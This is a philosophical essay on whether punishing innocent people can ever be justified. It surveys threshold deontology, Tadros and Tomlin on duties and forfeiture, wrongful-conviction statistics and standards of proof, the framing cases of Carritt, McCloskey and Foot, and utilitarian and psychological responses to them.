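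Moore accepts exceptions too. In an essay on torture published in 1989, he denied that we should allow a nuclear war rather than torture one innocent person. Philosophers call his position threshold deontology. Deontological views include moral constraints, and the threshold is the amount of harm at which a constraint stops applying. If we apply this position to punishment, officials may not jail an innocent person to prevent a few burglaries or even a few murders, but they may do so to prevent a disaster.

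The legal scholar Adam Kolber argues in *Punishment for the Greater Good* (2024) that retributivists face a dilemma. As Ryu and Sewell summarise it, an absolute ban is absurd and a threshold is unacceptably arbitrary. The charge of arbitrariness has some force. If Ruth's month in prison is forbidden when it would save ninety-nine people but permitted when it would save a hundred, the hundredth life seems to matter far more than the ninety-ninth, and nobody has explained why. A defender can reasonably reply that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap, and that we can recognise clear cases on either side. But this does not explain why the threshold falls roughly where it does.

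A more important question is whether someone who accepts a threshold has become a consequentialist who is merely reluctant to punish the innocent. Let *h* be the harm that punishment does to an innocent person and *b* the harm that it prevents. A simple utilitarian will punish her whenever *b* is greater than *h*, if no other option is better. A threshold deontologist might refuse unless *b* is greater than, say, 1,000 × *h*. They disagree about every case between *h* and 1,000 × *h*, which probably includes every case that a real prosecutor will face.

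A consequentialist could copy the threshold by treating unjust punishment as a thousand times worse than the same suffering from another cause. In Ruth's case, the two views would then agree. But suppose a corrupt police chief will jail five innocent people for a month unless an honest official jails one. The consequentialist counts 1,000 × *h* for jailing one person and 5,000 × *h* for letting five be jailed, and so jails the one. The threshold deontologist refuses because the harm prevented, 5 × *h*, is below the threshold of 1,000 × *h*.

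So the threshold view differs in kind from this sort of consequentialism, because its defenders are not trying to minimise unjust punishment. A consequentialist could reproduce the constraint by saying that each official should give special weight to injustices he himself commits, but would then have to give up the idea that everyone should promote the same good outcomes.

Retributivists and utilitarians may also differ once the threshold has been crossed. Duff agrees with Hart that punishing an innocent person in an emergency would still do her a significant wrong, which a utilitarian cannot recognise. He adds that utilitarians have to count the risk of discovery as a reason against framing someone, whereas an injustice is no less wrong if nobody finds out.

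### Duties in place of desert

Tadros wanted to protect innocent people without relying on desert. In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), he denies that anyone's suffering is good, even a murderer's, and justifies punishment by its power to deter. This exposes him to Kant's objection that deterrence uses people as a means. He answers that we may often use a person to achieve an end if she has an enforceable duty to pursue that end herself and to accept the same harm in doing so. If I could save your life and suffer only a few bruises, I would have to do it, and other people would be allowed to make me.

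According to Tadros, offenders have a special duty of this kind. A burglar who has failed in his duty not to harm his victim must do the next best thing and protect her from future harm, which he can do by undergoing a punishment that deters other people. An offender usually cannot protect his own victim in particular, so Tadros argues that offenders must take part in arrangements that protect one another's victims, and that victims can transfer their right to protection to their fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this transfer strained, since victims may have no duty to let the state share out what is owed to them, and adds that the theory does not seem to apply to victimless crimes.

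Tomlin shows that Tadros's "duty view" does not rule out punishing the innocent altogether, though Tadros often writes as if it did. On this view, offenders have duties to bear harm, but it does not follow that nobody else has them. Even a consequentialist could accept the view in its general form by adding that everyone has a duty to suffer whenever this would do more good than harm.

Tadros would not add that, but he believes in duties of rescue, and a month in prison is a small burden to bear to prevent a massacre. His view therefore implies that Ruth has an enforceable duty to go to prison. Tomlin thinks she would also have a duty to confess to a crime she did not commit, which means that officials may frame her. If they merely suspect her of a crime, they need not find out whether she did it, because she has a duty to serve the month either way.

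Tomlin thinks that jailing Ruth could be right, but he objects that Tadros cannot explain how punishing her differs from punishing a criminal. He imagines a guard who knows the truth about Ruth and walks between her cell and that of Sarah, a murderer whose fifteen-year sentence will deter three murders. Tadros has to say that both women are suffering, that their suffering is bad, and that both have a duty to bear it. Tomlin then gives Sarah the same one-month sentence as Ruth and has it avert an equally serious threat, so that a difference in sentences cannot explain why the cases feel different. A retributivist could still say that Sarah deserves her month and Ruth does not, but Tadros cannot, because he holds that the suffering of the guilty is no less bad than anyone else's.

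Tadros might reply that Sarah chose to commit murder, whereas Ruth chose nothing. Tomlin answers with the case of Beth, who volunteers for jail when terrorists threaten an attack unless the government imprisons an innocent person. After a week she changes her mind, but she now has a duty to stay because releasing her would set off the attack. She acquired that duty by her own choice, even more directly than Sarah did, yet we do not think of her as we think of a murderer. Tadros has also suggested that we have less reason to care about an offender's suffering, though it is just as bad, much as a parent cares less about other people's children. But the guard has no personal tie to either Sarah or Ruth. If he should care less about Sarah, it must be because of what she did, and it is hard to explain that without appealing to something like desert.

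Tomlin's own remedy is to bring back forfeiture. Sarah has forfeited her right not to be punished for useful ends, so jailing her does not infringe it. Ruth still has that right, so jailing her to prevent an atrocity infringes it. Tomlin thinks this is permissible but worse than giving Sarah the same punishment. Jailing Ruth in ordinary circumstances would violate her right. Tomlin can therefore allow the exception and still say that punishing the innocent is a different kind of act from punishing the guilty.

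A drawback is that Ruth now has both a duty to go to prison and a right not to be sent there, which Tadros has said makes little sense. Tomlin suggests that she has a duty to let other people infringe her right. In support, he argues that once the terrorists have gone away, we ought to compensate Ruth for her month in prison, but not Sarah, and that a surviving right would explain why. But there may be another explanation. If a man ruins an expensive coat while pulling a child out of a pond, we might think that the child's parents should pay for it, although he had a duty to jump in and no right to keep his coat dry by letting the child die. Perhaps we owe Ruth compensation for a similar reason, because it would be unfair to leave her with a burden she bore for everyone else.

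## Wrongful convictions: punishing innocent people without meaning to

Any state that punishes thousands of people will punish some who are innocent, and its officials know this in advance. They could prevent it by closing the courts, but they keep them open because courts do good, whether by reducing crime or by giving criminals what they deserve. Critics conclude that retributivists, too, accept the punishment of innocent people for the sake of something they value, and so cannot condemn utilitarians for doing the same.

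Philosophers have been making this charge since at least the 1970s. Jeffrey Brand-Ballard's *Innocents Lost* (2009) lists many of them, calls wrongful convictions a "statistical certainty", and classes the charge as a *tu quoque*, or "you too", argument. Such an argument can show at most that retributivists have given a bad reason for objecting to framing, or that they should also object to courts, so it cannot show that officials may frame anyone.

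### How often courts convict the wrong person

Hardly anyone looks at the evidence again after an ordinary conviction, so most mistakes go undetected. But lawyers and judges may keep examining a death sentence for decades. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, used that scrutiny to estimate how many people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent.

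Gross and colleagues began with 7,482 death sentences from 1973 to 2004 and, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Death Row Study* (2014), 107 exonerations of prisoners who were still under threat of execution. That is an exoneration rate of 1.4 per cent, which is too low because courts resentence many death-row prisoners to life imprisonment, and their chance of exoneration then drops sharply. They therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early.

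Suppose, for example, that 100 people are on death row. In the first ten years the courts clear one and resentence 49 to life, and in the next ten they clear one of the remaining 50. The raw exoneration rate is 2 per cent. But the chance of exoneration was 1 per cent in the first decade and 2 per cent in the second, so the estimate for people who stay on death row throughout is about 3 per cent.

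Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all stayed under sentence of death indefinitely. The Equal Justice Initiative's *National Academy of Sciences Study Shows High Rate of Innocence Among People* (2014) compares this with the 1.6 per cent whom courts had exonerated. The estimate is probably conservative, since an innocent prisoner can spend decades on death row without finding proof. Samuel Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that more than 200 other innocent defendants had been sentenced to death, besides the 138 people exonerated since 1973. He said that most of these other defendants had been resentenced to life "and then forgotten."

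The figure applies only to death sentences, and nobody has a comparable one for shoplifting. Gross and colleagues described the rate of false conviction across criminal justice as "not merely unknown but unknowable". *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about 1 to 5 per cent for capital cases and about 11 per cent in some special contexts, such as cases with DNA evidence.

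The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, counts the wrongful convictions that come to light. Toglia and colleagues give its total as 4,272 cases, 3,797 of them since 1989, and warn against treating such a count as a measure of how common wrongful convictions are. For example, the Tennessee Innocence Project's *Wrongful incarceration & criminal justice reform in Tennessee* reports only 41 exonerations in the state since 1989, ten of them secured by the Project, which was founded in 2019. The number may be low only because few people were looking for wrongful convictions for most of that time.

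The Registry's report on 2025, which the journalist Harold Levy excerpts in *April 14* (2026), records 97 exonerations that year, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since the one for 2013. The total will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. In 31 of the 97, no crime had occurred because, for example, someone had mistaken an accident or a suicide for a homicide, or had invented the accusation.

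Many of these convictions were not honest mistakes. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the Registry's finding of official misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases. In 55, officials failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence, and in 30 an official committed perjury. Misconduct may be more common among exonerations than among wrongful convictions generally, since proof of it helps to overturn a conviction. A detective who hides a witness statement may also believe he has the right man. But the Registry has recorded more than 200 people in Chicago who were falsely convicted after Sergeant Ronald Watts and his fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on them. Those officers knew what they were doing, so they violated the prohibition on intentionally punishing the innocent, and no theory of mistakes is needed to condemn them. The critics' objection concerns the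 wrongful convictions that would remain if every official were honest.

### Who intends what?

Suppose a country's courts convict 10,000 people a year, 200 of whom are innocent. A stricter standard of proof would halve the number of innocent people convicted, but also let 1,000 guilty people go free. The legislature knows these figures and keeps the old standard. Has it broken the ban on intentionally punishing the innocent?

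Retributivists usually answer that the legislators foresee the 200 wrongful convictions but do not intend them. If the legislators were given a reliable list of the innocent prisoners, they could release all 200 and still have everything they wanted. Officials who frame 100 people to frighten robbers could not do the same, because their plan depends on those convictions. George Schedler, who pressed the charge against retributivists in 1980, recognised that officials who run an ordinary penal system do not aim at the bad result but "voluntarily perform actions they know will have the objectionable result". Brand-Ballard complains that Schedler then ignored this difference, which many people think matters morally.

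A judge who jails a mother does not want her children to suffer, but a judge who jails an innocent man does want him to suffer, because he is the defendant. The judge is excused because he does not know the man is innocent. Legislators know that some defendants will be innocent, but they are not trying to make any of them suffer. A critic can still say that the state, which employs both the judge and the legislators, has both the aim and the knowledge.

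A retributivist can reply that even the state does not know that any particular prisoner is innocent. It knows only that, of 10,000 people who each seem guilty, about 200 are innocent. The prohibition is about what officials may do to an individual, and they break it when they learn that a particular person is innocent and punish him anyway.

This seems right, but it protects only a state that would act on the information if it had it. Toglia and colleagues explain that American appeal courts mainly check whether the trial followed the rules, and generally do not reconsider how believable the witnesses were. Of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA evidence in the United States, only 28 had won any relief on appeal. The courts had upheld the other convictions, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt. A state that makes innocence this hard to prove begins to resemble a prosecutor who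 refuses to open a file that might clear the defendant.

The appeal to intention also permits too much. Suppose the legislature lowered the standard of proof so far that 3,000 of the 10,000 people convicted were innocent. It would still not intend to punish any innocent person. Retributivists would surely condemn such a system, but a ban on intentionally punishing the innocent gives them no ground for doing so. They need another principle about how much risk of punishing the innocent a state may take.

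### The right standard of proof

Walen's view that punishers act permissibly if they have met the right standard of proof is a start. It implies that every honest juror in the 200 wrongful convictions acted permissibly, if the old standard was the right one. But the legislature has to decide whether that standard is right, and it can't do so by pointing out that the jurors applied it correctly.

Most English-speaking countries require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". According to Walen's 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan questioned this standard in 2011, and Walen responded in 2015. The case for a lower standard depends largely on what guilty people do after an acquittal. Suppose the 1,000 guilty people whom the stricter standard frees would commit 300 serious assaults during the years they would otherwise have been in prison. The stricter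 standard then spares 100 innocent people a prison sentence but allows 300 assaults on other people, who are just as innocent.

The state itself imprisons the 100, whereas other people commit the assaults, so a retributivist has good reason to give the wrongful convictions more weight. But this cannot be a reason to prevent them whatever the consequences, because the state could always spare a few more innocent people by raising the standard of proof again, until it convicted nobody. Anyone who stops before that point accepts some wrongful convictions for the sake of the rightful ones.

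The overall error rate makes keeping the old standard look better than it is. The old standard convicts 1,100 people whom the stricter one would acquit, and 100 of them are innocent. That is one in eleven, compared with one in fifty among all prisoners. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The stricter standard would acquit exactly ten more guilty people for each innocent person it spares, so it is preferable by Blackstone's maxim.

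An example from Brand-Ballard suggests that a state needs more justification for imposing such a risk than that everyone shares it and is safer for having courts. He imagines a law that picks a man called Ian at random and makes him suffer for some public purpose. The law burdens everybody equally before the draw, yet we condemn it because of what it does to Ian. If the old standard of proof is easier to defend than a lottery that jails 100 random citizens a year, the reason cannot be that its risks are smaller or more evenly spread. Unlike Ian, the people wrongly convicted under that standard had trials meant to find out whether they were guilty and to release them if they were not.

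### How much risk can a retributivist accept?

Retributivists could forbid any risk of punishing an innocent person. They would then have to reject both standards of proof, along with any court that made even one mistake in a million convictions. Some opponents of the death penalty come close to this view when they argue that a state that carries out executions, knowing some will kill innocent people, might as well be killing them on purpose. But by the same reasoning, prisons would be wrong too, since courts also send innocent people there. Almost everyone who accepts prisons must therefore either allow some risk or deny that risking a wrongful punishment is the same as intending one.

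At the other extreme, a retributivist might weigh deserved punishments against undeserved ones, as in the case of the gang's bookkeeper. The critics' charge is fair against this version. If the sentences are of similar length, this retributivist keeps the old standard unless one undeserved sentence is more than ten times as bad as one deserved sentence is good.

A more plausible version combines the ban on intentional punishment with a duty to take care. According to Brand-Ballard, both Antony Duff and the legal philosopher Larry Alexander reply to the charge by saying that states take reasonable precautions against convicting the innocent. Sometimes a state clearly has not. The Registry describes how scores of people in Harris County, Texas, pleaded guilty to possessing illegal drugs before laboratory results showed that they had none. Waiting for the results would have taken some time but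 would not have freed anyone who was guilty, so a retributivist can condemn the failure to wait without weighing innocent people against anything important.

The stricter standard of proof is a precaution with a much bigger downside, because it frees 1,000 guilty people. Whether it is "reasonable" to demand it depends on how bad the wrongful convictions it prevents are, compared with the good that the rightful convictions it gives up would do. So a retributivist who relies on reasonable precautions must also weigh results when deciding how much risk to accept. This is a real concession, but it does not commit the retributivist to framing anybody. Similarly, a driver who accepts a small chance of killing a pedestrian in order to get to work faster does not have to accept that she may run one over deliberately for the same reason.

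How much risk is acceptable may also depend on whether the state can correct its mistakes. If the estimate by Gross and colleagues is correct, about 41 of every 1,000 people sentenced to death are innocent, and the state cannot release or compensate them once it has executed them. A retributivist could therefore accept a 4 per cent error rate for prison and reject it for the death penalty. But life sentences get much less scrutiny than death sentences, so a state that abolished the death penalty might discover fewer of its mistakes unless it reviewed long prison sentences just as carefully.

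### Prisoners' wives and husbands

The main argument of *Innocents Lost* (not to be confused with Tomlin's *Innocence lost*) is about innocent people whom the state burdens knowingly and individually. Brand-Ballard criticizes a common argument from telishment, Rawls's word for a practice in which officials may condemn innocent people for the public good. Telishment seems wrong even if it prevents crime. Many philosophers explain this by saying that the state deliberately harms someone who does not deserve it, and they infer that other policies with the same feature must be wrong too. Critics of California's "three strikes" law, for example, object that it gave a man named Ewing twenty-five years to life for stealing three golf clubs, far more than he deserved for the theft.

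Brand-Ballard applies the same reasoning to a rule that hardly anyone objects to. George is in a Nebraska prison for a crime he committed, and his wife, Martha, wants to be with him. The prison keeps her out except during visiting hours, by force if necessary, though she has done nothing to deserve this. If it is always wrong for a state to deliberately harm people who do not deserve it, then restricting visits to set hours is a serious injustice. Brand-Ballard does not expect us to accept that conclusion. He thinks we should stop trusting the inference from telishment to other policies, though he does not defend telishment itself.

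The guards turn Martha away on purpose, because that is how they keep George from her company. Michael Green, who reviewed the paper in 2011 for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work, agrees with Brand-Ballard that officials cannot claim to intend only George's suffering and dismiss hers as a side effect. They would gladly keep George from Martha without also depriving her of him if they could, but officials who frame a man would also gladly reduce crime without harming him.

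Green's comparison overlooks the fact that officials who plan to frame someone need a victim, whereas the prison could carry on as before if Martha were delighted to be rid of George or if he had never married. Brand-Ballard accepts that Nebraska could punish George if Martha did not exist, but points out that, since the couple do want to see each other, keeping her out makes George's punishment worse. That is true, and it makes the difference between intended harms and side effects less clear here than in the case of the mother and her children.

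Another reply is that George's guilt explains why the prison may separate the couple. Brand-Ballard imagines a country, Chaperonia, that keeps innocent husbands and wives apart. That would plainly be wrong, but on this reply, perhaps only because both spouses are innocent. He answers that the reply concedes the argument, because it allows one person's crime to justify coercing someone else who deserves better.

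His answer works against anyone who believes that a state may never deliberately burden people more than they deserve. But the prohibition covers only punishment, and Nebraska does not punish Martha. It does not accuse her, condemn her or lock her up, and it would turn away any other visitor who came at midnight. Like a patient in quarantine, she falls outside the prohibition. Ewing's case is closer to telishment, because his whole sentence was punishment, including any part he did not deserve. So critics of the three-strikes law can keep their argument if they base it on undeserved punishment rather than undeserved harm in general. They then have to explain why undeserved punishment is worse than other undeserved harm, and the condemnation it carries is probably part of the answer.

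Brand-Ballard explains differently why telishment is wrong and limiting prison visiting hours is not. He thinks the undeserved harm each policy imposes counts against it, and that their circumstances make the difference. Letting spouses into prisons at all hours would be expensive. Letting officials condemn innocent people would, in any normal society, give them a convenient excuse to punish anyone they disagreed with. The Chicago police cases show that the worry about abuse is realistic. But if abuse were the decisive objection, telishment might be permissible in a society with perfectly trustworthy officials, and most retributivists would say that its victims had the same complaint there as anywhere else.

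In a footnote, Brand-Ballard concedes to his opponents that accepting limited visiting hours does not commit us to letting a prison harm Martha as a means of hurting George further. A guard who locks the gate at five o'clock and a guard who torments Martha so that George will hear about it both burden an innocent woman, but only the second guard's plan depends on her suffering.

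## The framing cases and the utilitarians who accept them

Critics of utilitarianism have described many cases in which someone frames an innocent person for the public good. The cases differ in who does the framing, what it prevents and how certain its results are, and these details affect which replies a utilitarian can give.

### Carritt, McCloskey and Foot

The Oxford philosopher E. F. Carritt told an early version in *Ethical and Political Thinking* (1947). A very cruel crime has become common, and the police cannot catch anyone who commits it. Carritt pointed out that it might then be "highly expedient" to hang an innocent man as an example, provided everyone thought he was guilty. Potential criminals respond to what they believe, so his death would frighten them as much as a real criminal's would. Carritt found only one way in which it fell short of an ideal utilitarian punishment.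 An innocent man is less likely than a real felon to commit such crimes in future, so killing him prevents less. (Rawls, who quotes the passage, replied that Carritt had not said what kind of institution would carry out the hanging.)

Carritt's utilitarian has to guess how many crimes one hanging would deter. Ryu and Sewell argue that in a country that punishes 100,000 people a year, one punishment more or less hardly affects general deterrence unless the case is well publicised. If so, a utilitarian there has little reason to punish an innocent person. Carritt's country is not punishing anyone for the crime in question, so a single hanging might deter more, but its benefits would still be remote and hard to measure.

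In a 1957 article, the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a case where framing an innocent man has an immediate benefit. He imagined a town where a rape has stirred up hatred of Black people. Most residents blame a particular Black man, but the sheriff knows he is innocent. If the sheriff frames him, he will prevent riots that would probably kill some of the town's Black residents. If he keeps looking for the rapist, the riots will go ahead. The sheriff can foresee the benefit of framing the man by predicting what the crowd will do, without relying on a theory of deterrence.

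McCloskey (1965) changed the story again in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*. In this version, mobs are already killing Black people after a rape, and a utilitarian visitor could stop them by giving false evidence against an innocent man. The visitor holds no public office, so a theory about how officials should behave does not cover him. McCloskey concluded that the visitor would have a duty to lie, since utilitarianism "dictates unjust punishments" rather than merely permitting them. He thought this was true of both act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own effects, and rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows rules that have good effects.

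In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot compared framing with another way of sacrificing one person for several. In one case, rioters holding five hostages demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where one man is working or onto another where five are. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but the judge's plan appals them. Their objection to the plan therefore cannot simply be that one person would die to save five.

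One explanation is that the judge intends a death and the driver only foresees one. Foot preferred to say that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge would be killing one man to rescue five others from the mob, and Foot thought the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

Neither explanation depends on punishment, so both would apply in the same way if the judge had quietly strangled a stranger because the mob asked him to. Foot's case therefore supports a constraint against killing people to save others, but it does not show how much worse the trial and the false condemnation make the killing. The example of Ruth, whom a government jails for a month because terrorists demand it, comes closer to isolating punishment, but people's reactions to it are much less firm.

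### The argument and a worked case

The philosophy blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Problem of Punishing the Innocent* (2011) sets out the objection in numbered steps. A slightly different version goes as follows:

1. If utilitarianism is true, people ought always to do whatever produces the most well-being.
2. In some possible circumstances, framing an innocent person would produce the most well-being.
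3. So if utilitarianism is true, there are possible circumstances in which someone ought to frame an innocent person.
4. Framing an innocent person would be wrong even in those circumstances.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, so a utilitarian has to reject a premise. A framing that stays secret could still deter crime, because the public sees a crime followed by a punishment, just as usual. This answers one objection to the premise that framing could produce the most well-being, which is that punishment deters crime only if it reliably follows crime, and punishing innocent people would break the link. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that the premise requires only that framing could work, not that a whole system of punishment could rely on it.

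Suppose a sheriff thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a riot that would kill ten people. He can prevent it by framing one man, whom the state will execute, but if the truth came out, the reaction would kill another 30 people. If he frames no one, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If he frames the man, it is 1 + 30*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. When *p* is 20 per cent, the total is 7 and a utilitarian sheriff ought to frame the man, but at 30 per cent it is 10 and he ought not to. The two options are equally good when *p* is about 27 per cent.

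Nobody could estimate the chance of keeping a secret that precisely. Suppose ten people have to know about the plan, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of talking. The chance of exposure is then about 26 per cent, and the expected number of deaths with framing is 8.9, slightly better than 9. If each has a 4 per cent chance of talking, the chance of exposure is about 34 per cent and the expected number of deaths rises to about 11. So whether the sheriff ought to frame the man depends on whether his accomplices are 97 or 96 per cent reliable.

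A utilitarian can reasonably conclude that sheriffs should never frame an innocent man, because a sheriff who badly wants to prevent a riot will probably be too optimistic about keeping the framing secret. R. M. Hare, an Oxford utilitarian, built a theory around the idea that people usually do better by sticking to firm principles than by calculating. But a critic can object to the calculation itself, however well the sheriff does it. It counts the framed man's death as 1, and would also count it as 1 if he were guilty. His innocence affects the result only because it creates a secret that might get out.

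### Are the cases too fanciful?

Sprigge (1965) argued in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey* that McCloskey's examples are "often fanciful in character" and that this takes away much of their force. He thought unmodified act-utilitarianism gave the best moral basis for thinking about punishment, and he agreed with McCloskey that retreating to rule-utilitarianism was an absurd way to answer the objection.

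His complaint is only partly fair. Mobs have lynched people over false accusations, and police officers in Chicago have framed people. The fanciful part is the sheriff's knowledge that framing will work, that nothing else will, and that nobody will ever find out. We may not fully believe this even when a philosopher tells us to assume it. Most people know of officials who lied and of clever plans that went wrong, so a reader who thinks framing would be wrong even if it saved lives may partly be doubting that it would save them.

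Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that it may be too much to require a moral principle to give acceptable results in every possible world, and that we could instead consider what is likely to happen in this one. That would be a fair way to judge practical guidance for sheriffs, but not a theory's basic principle, which is supposed to hold in any circumstances.

Less fanciful cases are easy to find. In *Corlett on Kant, Hegel, and Retribution*, Brooks (2001) discusses one from the philosopher J. Angelo Corlett, who asks whether utilitarians could justify a single, minor punishment of an innocent person whom nobody knows. For example, a magistrate might fine a passing stranger for breaking a window because two feuding neighbours each blame the other for it. This case involves no riot or execution, and the stranger will probably pay the fine and leave.

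Brooks thinks Corlett is attacking a "naive" utilitarianism that hardly anyone holds. He says that Bentham, James Mill and John Stuart Mill all required guilt for legal punishment. The only exceptions he can think of are Thomas Hobbes and the Italian penal reformer Cesare Beccaria, who would allow punishing the innocent in emergencies that threatened the state. Brooks also cites Bentham's rule against "groundless" punishment, which he takes to forbid punishment where there is no wrongdoing or evil to prevent. But in Carritt's case there is wrongdoing to prevent, because the real criminals are still free. And even if every utilitarian had condemned framing, their principle might still imply that it is sometimes right.

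### Utilitarians who accept the conclusion

Brooks's list leaves out J. J. C. Smart, probably the best-known utilitarian to accept the conclusion. Smart discussed McCloskey's sheriff in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Bernard Williams. He began with the usual reply that someone might discover the sheriff's dishonesty, but granted that McCloskey could rewrite the case to remove that risk. A utilitarian would then have to admit that he might face circumstances in which he ought to be unjust. Smart wrote that he was "not happy" about this even in his most utilitarian moods, and hoped that such circumstances would never arise.

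The American philosopher Daniel Dennett later included the verb "outsmart" in a joke dictionary of words based on philosophers' names. To outsmart an opponent is to accept the conclusion that the opponent thought was absurd. In Dennett's sample sentence, the speaker agrees that it is sometimes just to hang an innocent man.

McCloskey tested a general principle against our feelings about a particular case. Smart was inclined to distrust those feelings, which may be left over from how our parents raised us. Sprigge argued that a utilitarianism that never conflicted with ordinary moral opinion could not criticise that opinion. This is a good point, since ordinary opinion has at various times accepted slavery and judicial torture. But utilitarians rely on moral feelings too, such as the feeling that everyone's suffering matters equally. They need a reason to trust that feeling more than the one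 about the sheriff.

Mirko Bagaric and Kumar Amarasekara, two legal scholars in Australia, argued in *The Errors of Retributivism* (2000) that people already accept sacrificing innocent people in other extreme situations, such as war, and so cannot consistently treat punishing the innocent as unthinkable. Howard Simmons, whose book is discussed in Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that even the intuition against framing weakens when we think hard about a desperate case, because both outcomes are so bad.

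Utilitarians who accept framing may well be right about desperate cases, but utilitarianism also requires framing when the gain is small. If the chance of exposure in the worked case is 26 per cent, framing reduces the expected number of deaths from 9 to 8.8, and a utilitarian sheriff ought to do it to save an expected 0.2 lives. Someone who would frame a man to save a city can consistently refuse to frame him for so small a gain. The comparison with war is also imperfect, since people who accept civilian deaths in war are usually thinking of deaths that are a side effect, and no court has falsely condemned the civilians.

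Kolber accepts the conclusion too. In a passage that Ryu and Sewell quote, he writes of his dispute with retributivists who allow exceptions for catastrophes that "we're just haggling over the price". He explains the intuition against punishing innocent people as a shortcut that works well when we cannot predict the consequences. He is a consequentialist for humane reasons. According to Brooklyn Law School's *Punishment Theories in the Here and Now* (2024), he wants to give more weight to prisoners' suffering and rely less on prisons.

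Kolber's claim is also limited. Wallace-Wolf (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, *Punishment for the Greater Good*, explains that Kolber defends consequentialism only as better than standard retributivism at deciding about incarceration "in the here and now", not as the correct moral theory. Wallace-Wolf replies that theories are mainly true or false, not more or less useful. This matters for the framing cases because a theory could be an excellent guide to sentencing burglars and still be wrong about why nobody should frame an innocent person.

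Ryu and Sewell note that Kolber wants a theory to justify each particular decision, such as a juror's vote to convict, and does not think we should justify the practice of punishment first. The sheriff's choice whether to frame an innocent person is one such decision, so Kolber cannot settle it just by pointing out that honest courts are generally a good thing. Concentrating on the here and now, where sheriffs rarely face this choice, therefore may not dispose of the case.

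### Anscombe's refusal

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, did not think the sheriff's question deserved an answer. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the paper that introduced the word "consequentialism", she wrote of someone who thinks, in advance, that it might be right to procure the judicial execution of an innocent person, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

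Anscombe was more forgiving of people who faced the choice in real life, and called someone who considered punishing an innocent person in that situation "a normally tempted human being". When she read the paper aloud, somebody raised the case of a government told to execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would prevent the war. She also objected that cases like this assume there are only two options. The government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape.

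The objection about options is useful against anyone who draws practical lessons from the sheriff case, but it does not answer Smart, who was willing to suppose that every alternative had failed. Anscombe's refusal to argue is harder to assess. We would not want a judge who regularly considered framing innocent people, even if he always decided against it, and many utilitarians would agree. But Anscombe was writing about what people think in a philosophical discussion, where nobody is in danger. If it is corrupt to treat the question as open there, it is also corrupt to believe, as many retributivists do, that preventing a catastrophe could justify breaking the ban.

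Other critics do argue with utilitarians who accept the conclusion, and say that they leave out the injustice. Brooks quotes the philosopher Igor Primoratz, who claims that a utilitarian is "immune to this sense of the tragic" and would punish an innocent person without compunction. This is false of Smart. But Smart explained his unhappiness by saying that any injustice causes misery, so it is not clear that he had anything to regret apart from the misery.

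Kolber says that consequentialists can feel regret too, but Ryu and Sewell reply that the regret would be the same whether the person punished was innocent or guilty. They add that a pure consequentialist needs equally good reasons for any two punishments that cause exactly the same suffering.

Suppose Foot's rioters will release the hostages if the judge executes either of two prisoners. One is a murderer who is now too ill to hurt anyone, and the other is innocent. They would suffer equally and lose equally happy years, nobody would ever learn the truth about either, and all other effects would be the same. A utilitarian judge could choose between them by tossing a coin. Nearly everyone else would think that if the judge must execute one of them, it should be the murderer. This is a better objection than the original one because someone who thinks the judge should save the hostages can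 still accept it.

A judge who felt no preference would probably be dangerous in office, as a utilitarian might point out. That is a reason to want judges to care about guilt, but it doesn't show that guilt matters in itself. A consequentialist who counted innocent people's suffering as worse would get the right answer about the two prisoners, but only by bringing in desert, which Kolber refuses to do.

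### Do most people share the intuition?

McCloskey said that the punishments utilitarianism requires are unacceptable to "the common moral consciousness". Psychologists can help test this claim. In a study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, American students of European descent and Chinese students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone immediately, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

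Fitzpatrick (2014) reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that the Americans tended to say the authorities had not done the right thing, whereas the Chinese students tended to say they had. The researchers also asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference between the groups' answers. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias therefore argued that the students disagreed about morality, not the facts.

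This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The study was still unpublished when Fitzpatrick discussed it, and he reports which way each group leaned but not how many students took part or how large the difference was. The Chinese students also tended to say that the townspeople were responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which, as Fitzpatrick points out, suggests that they cared about what happened to him. The two groups may have agreed that individual liberty and social harmony both matter but disagreed about which should take priority.

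Nobody seems to have published a replication. Later international studies have used cases closer to Foot's tram. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. On average across countries, about 81 per cent accepted diverting a trolley towards one person, but only about 51 per cent accepted pushing someone in front of it. The three dilemmas ranked in the same order of acceptance in every country, though the strength of the preferences varied. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice in societies where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, as it is in much of East Asia. So if Chinese students really are readier to approve of framing, a general willingness to sacrifice individuals is probably not the reason.

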